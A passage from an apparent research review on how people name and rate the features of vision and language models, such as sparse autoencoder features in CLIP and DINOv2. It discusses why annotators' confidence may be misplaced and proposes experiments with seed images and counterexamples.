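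Madsen and colleagues also found that lists rated more coherent received higher-rated names, with a correlation of 0.42 for names that people wrote. A feeling that examples belong together is therefore a useful but unreliable sign that someone will find a good name. The coherence rating isn't quite a confidence rating, because it describes the list rather than the annotator's own answer. The concepts also came from labels that a program assigned to texts, not from a trained network's activations.

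In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) had people judge pictures instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on a modified version of CLIP and tested 908 of the features. For each one, participants saw the top five images and the regions where the feature was active, and rated how consistent the concept was from 1 to 5. The researchers planned to have five people answer each question. Participants rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least 3.

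Features that were active in fewer pictures received slightly higher ratings, and the names people gave them were slightly closer to the automatic names. Wittenmayer and colleagues explain that general features respond to more varied pictures, so their top five pictures may look less consistent and be harder to sum up in a name. For example, a viewer could give a low rating to a feature that responds reliably to "vehicle" because its top pictures include a boat, a bicycle and a lorry.

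The questions also included 92 sets of random pictures with random highlighted regions. The researchers excluded anyone who rated one of these above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. Some may have been careless, but others may have looked hard and found a concept, as annotators of random sentences did in the study of BERT's neurons. Excluding these people makes the ratings more reliable but removes evidence of how easily people see a concept where there isn't one.

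These studies don't show that pictures produce more agreement than words, because they used different concepts, questions and people. They also worded the naming task differently. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked for one or two words, Madsen and colleagues allowed a short phrase, and Colin and colleagues asked for a short sentence. A two-word limit would probably make descriptions more alike, because people could write "dog" but not describe which way it is facing.

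### Why confidence can be misplaced

People may be too confident because similar-looking examples are easy to name. Someone who sees nine pictures of dogs on lawns quickly thinks of a name and may take this ease as a sign that the name is right. People may also be overconfident because they rarely see a case that would refute the name. None of the studies tested either explanation directly, but some of their results are relevant.

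In the ratings of CLIP's features, those with less varied pictures seemed slightly more consistent and were slightly easier to name, which fits the idea that similarity makes naming easier. More coherent word lists also led to better names, so the feeling that something is easy to name has some basis. If that feeling misleads people, it is because it is only a partial guide to how good the name is.

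This explanation is compatible with DINOv2's results because pictures can be alike in several ways at once. People may therefore name its top images confidently but choose different names. Suppose that nine pictures all show a dog, a lawn and bright sunlight, and that a third of people name the dog, a third the lawn and a third the sunlight. Each name fits all nine pictures, so everyone has reason to feel confident, but two people choose the same name only a third of the time.

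This would also explain why people did badly at pointing to DINOv2's features. They would know what the images had in common but not which part activated the feature. Colin and colleagues found that foundation models tend to have more diffuse features, which fits this account, but they didn't measure how similar the nine images looked to people. If this explanation is right, features with more similar images should receive higher confidence ratings, even when agreement is the same. The researchers could check this with the answers they already have.

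Neither task included contrary cases, which can show that a description is too broad. In the description task, all nine pictures and the synthetic image activated the feature strongly. The annotators of the word lists saw only words associated with the concept. For example, Madsen and colleagues' instructions for an automated judge list "Penguin", "Wiley", "ISBN", "paperback" and "imprint" as words for academic publishers. A person who saw this list could write "books" and find nothing wrong with it. A second list, of words that occur often in texts about novels but rarely in texts about academic publishers, would show that "books" is too broad.

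The control experiment by Colin and colleagues suggested that people use contrary evidence when they have it, but it didn't test whether pictures that hardly activate a feature make people less confident in a wrong name. In the earlier study of beer reviews, people became more accurate but less confident once they had an explanation. That result fits the idea that extra information can correct false confidence, but the study concerned a model's predictions, and the explanations weren't counterexamples.

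Missing counterexamples also can't explain the differences between models by themselves. The displays for all six models lacked them, but people were more confident about DINOv2 than about SigLIP, and agreement was low for both. The lack of counterexamples could raise confidence for every model, while the similarity of the images could determine which features it rises most for.

A seed input could help test these explanations because it's one of the few examples in a typical display that doesn't have to resemble the top images. Colin and colleagues already have a seed for every feature they studied, so they could show one group the current display and another the same display with the seed and its activation added. If people are too confident because they see nothing that contradicts their interpretation, confidence should fall when a strongly active seed doesn't fit the name they would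 otherwise have chosen, and stay the same or rise when it does. A third group could see nine images that are more varied than the current ones but activate the feature almost as strongly. If this group is less confident but better at predicting how the feature responds to new images, then confidence in the current display came partly from how alike the top images looked.
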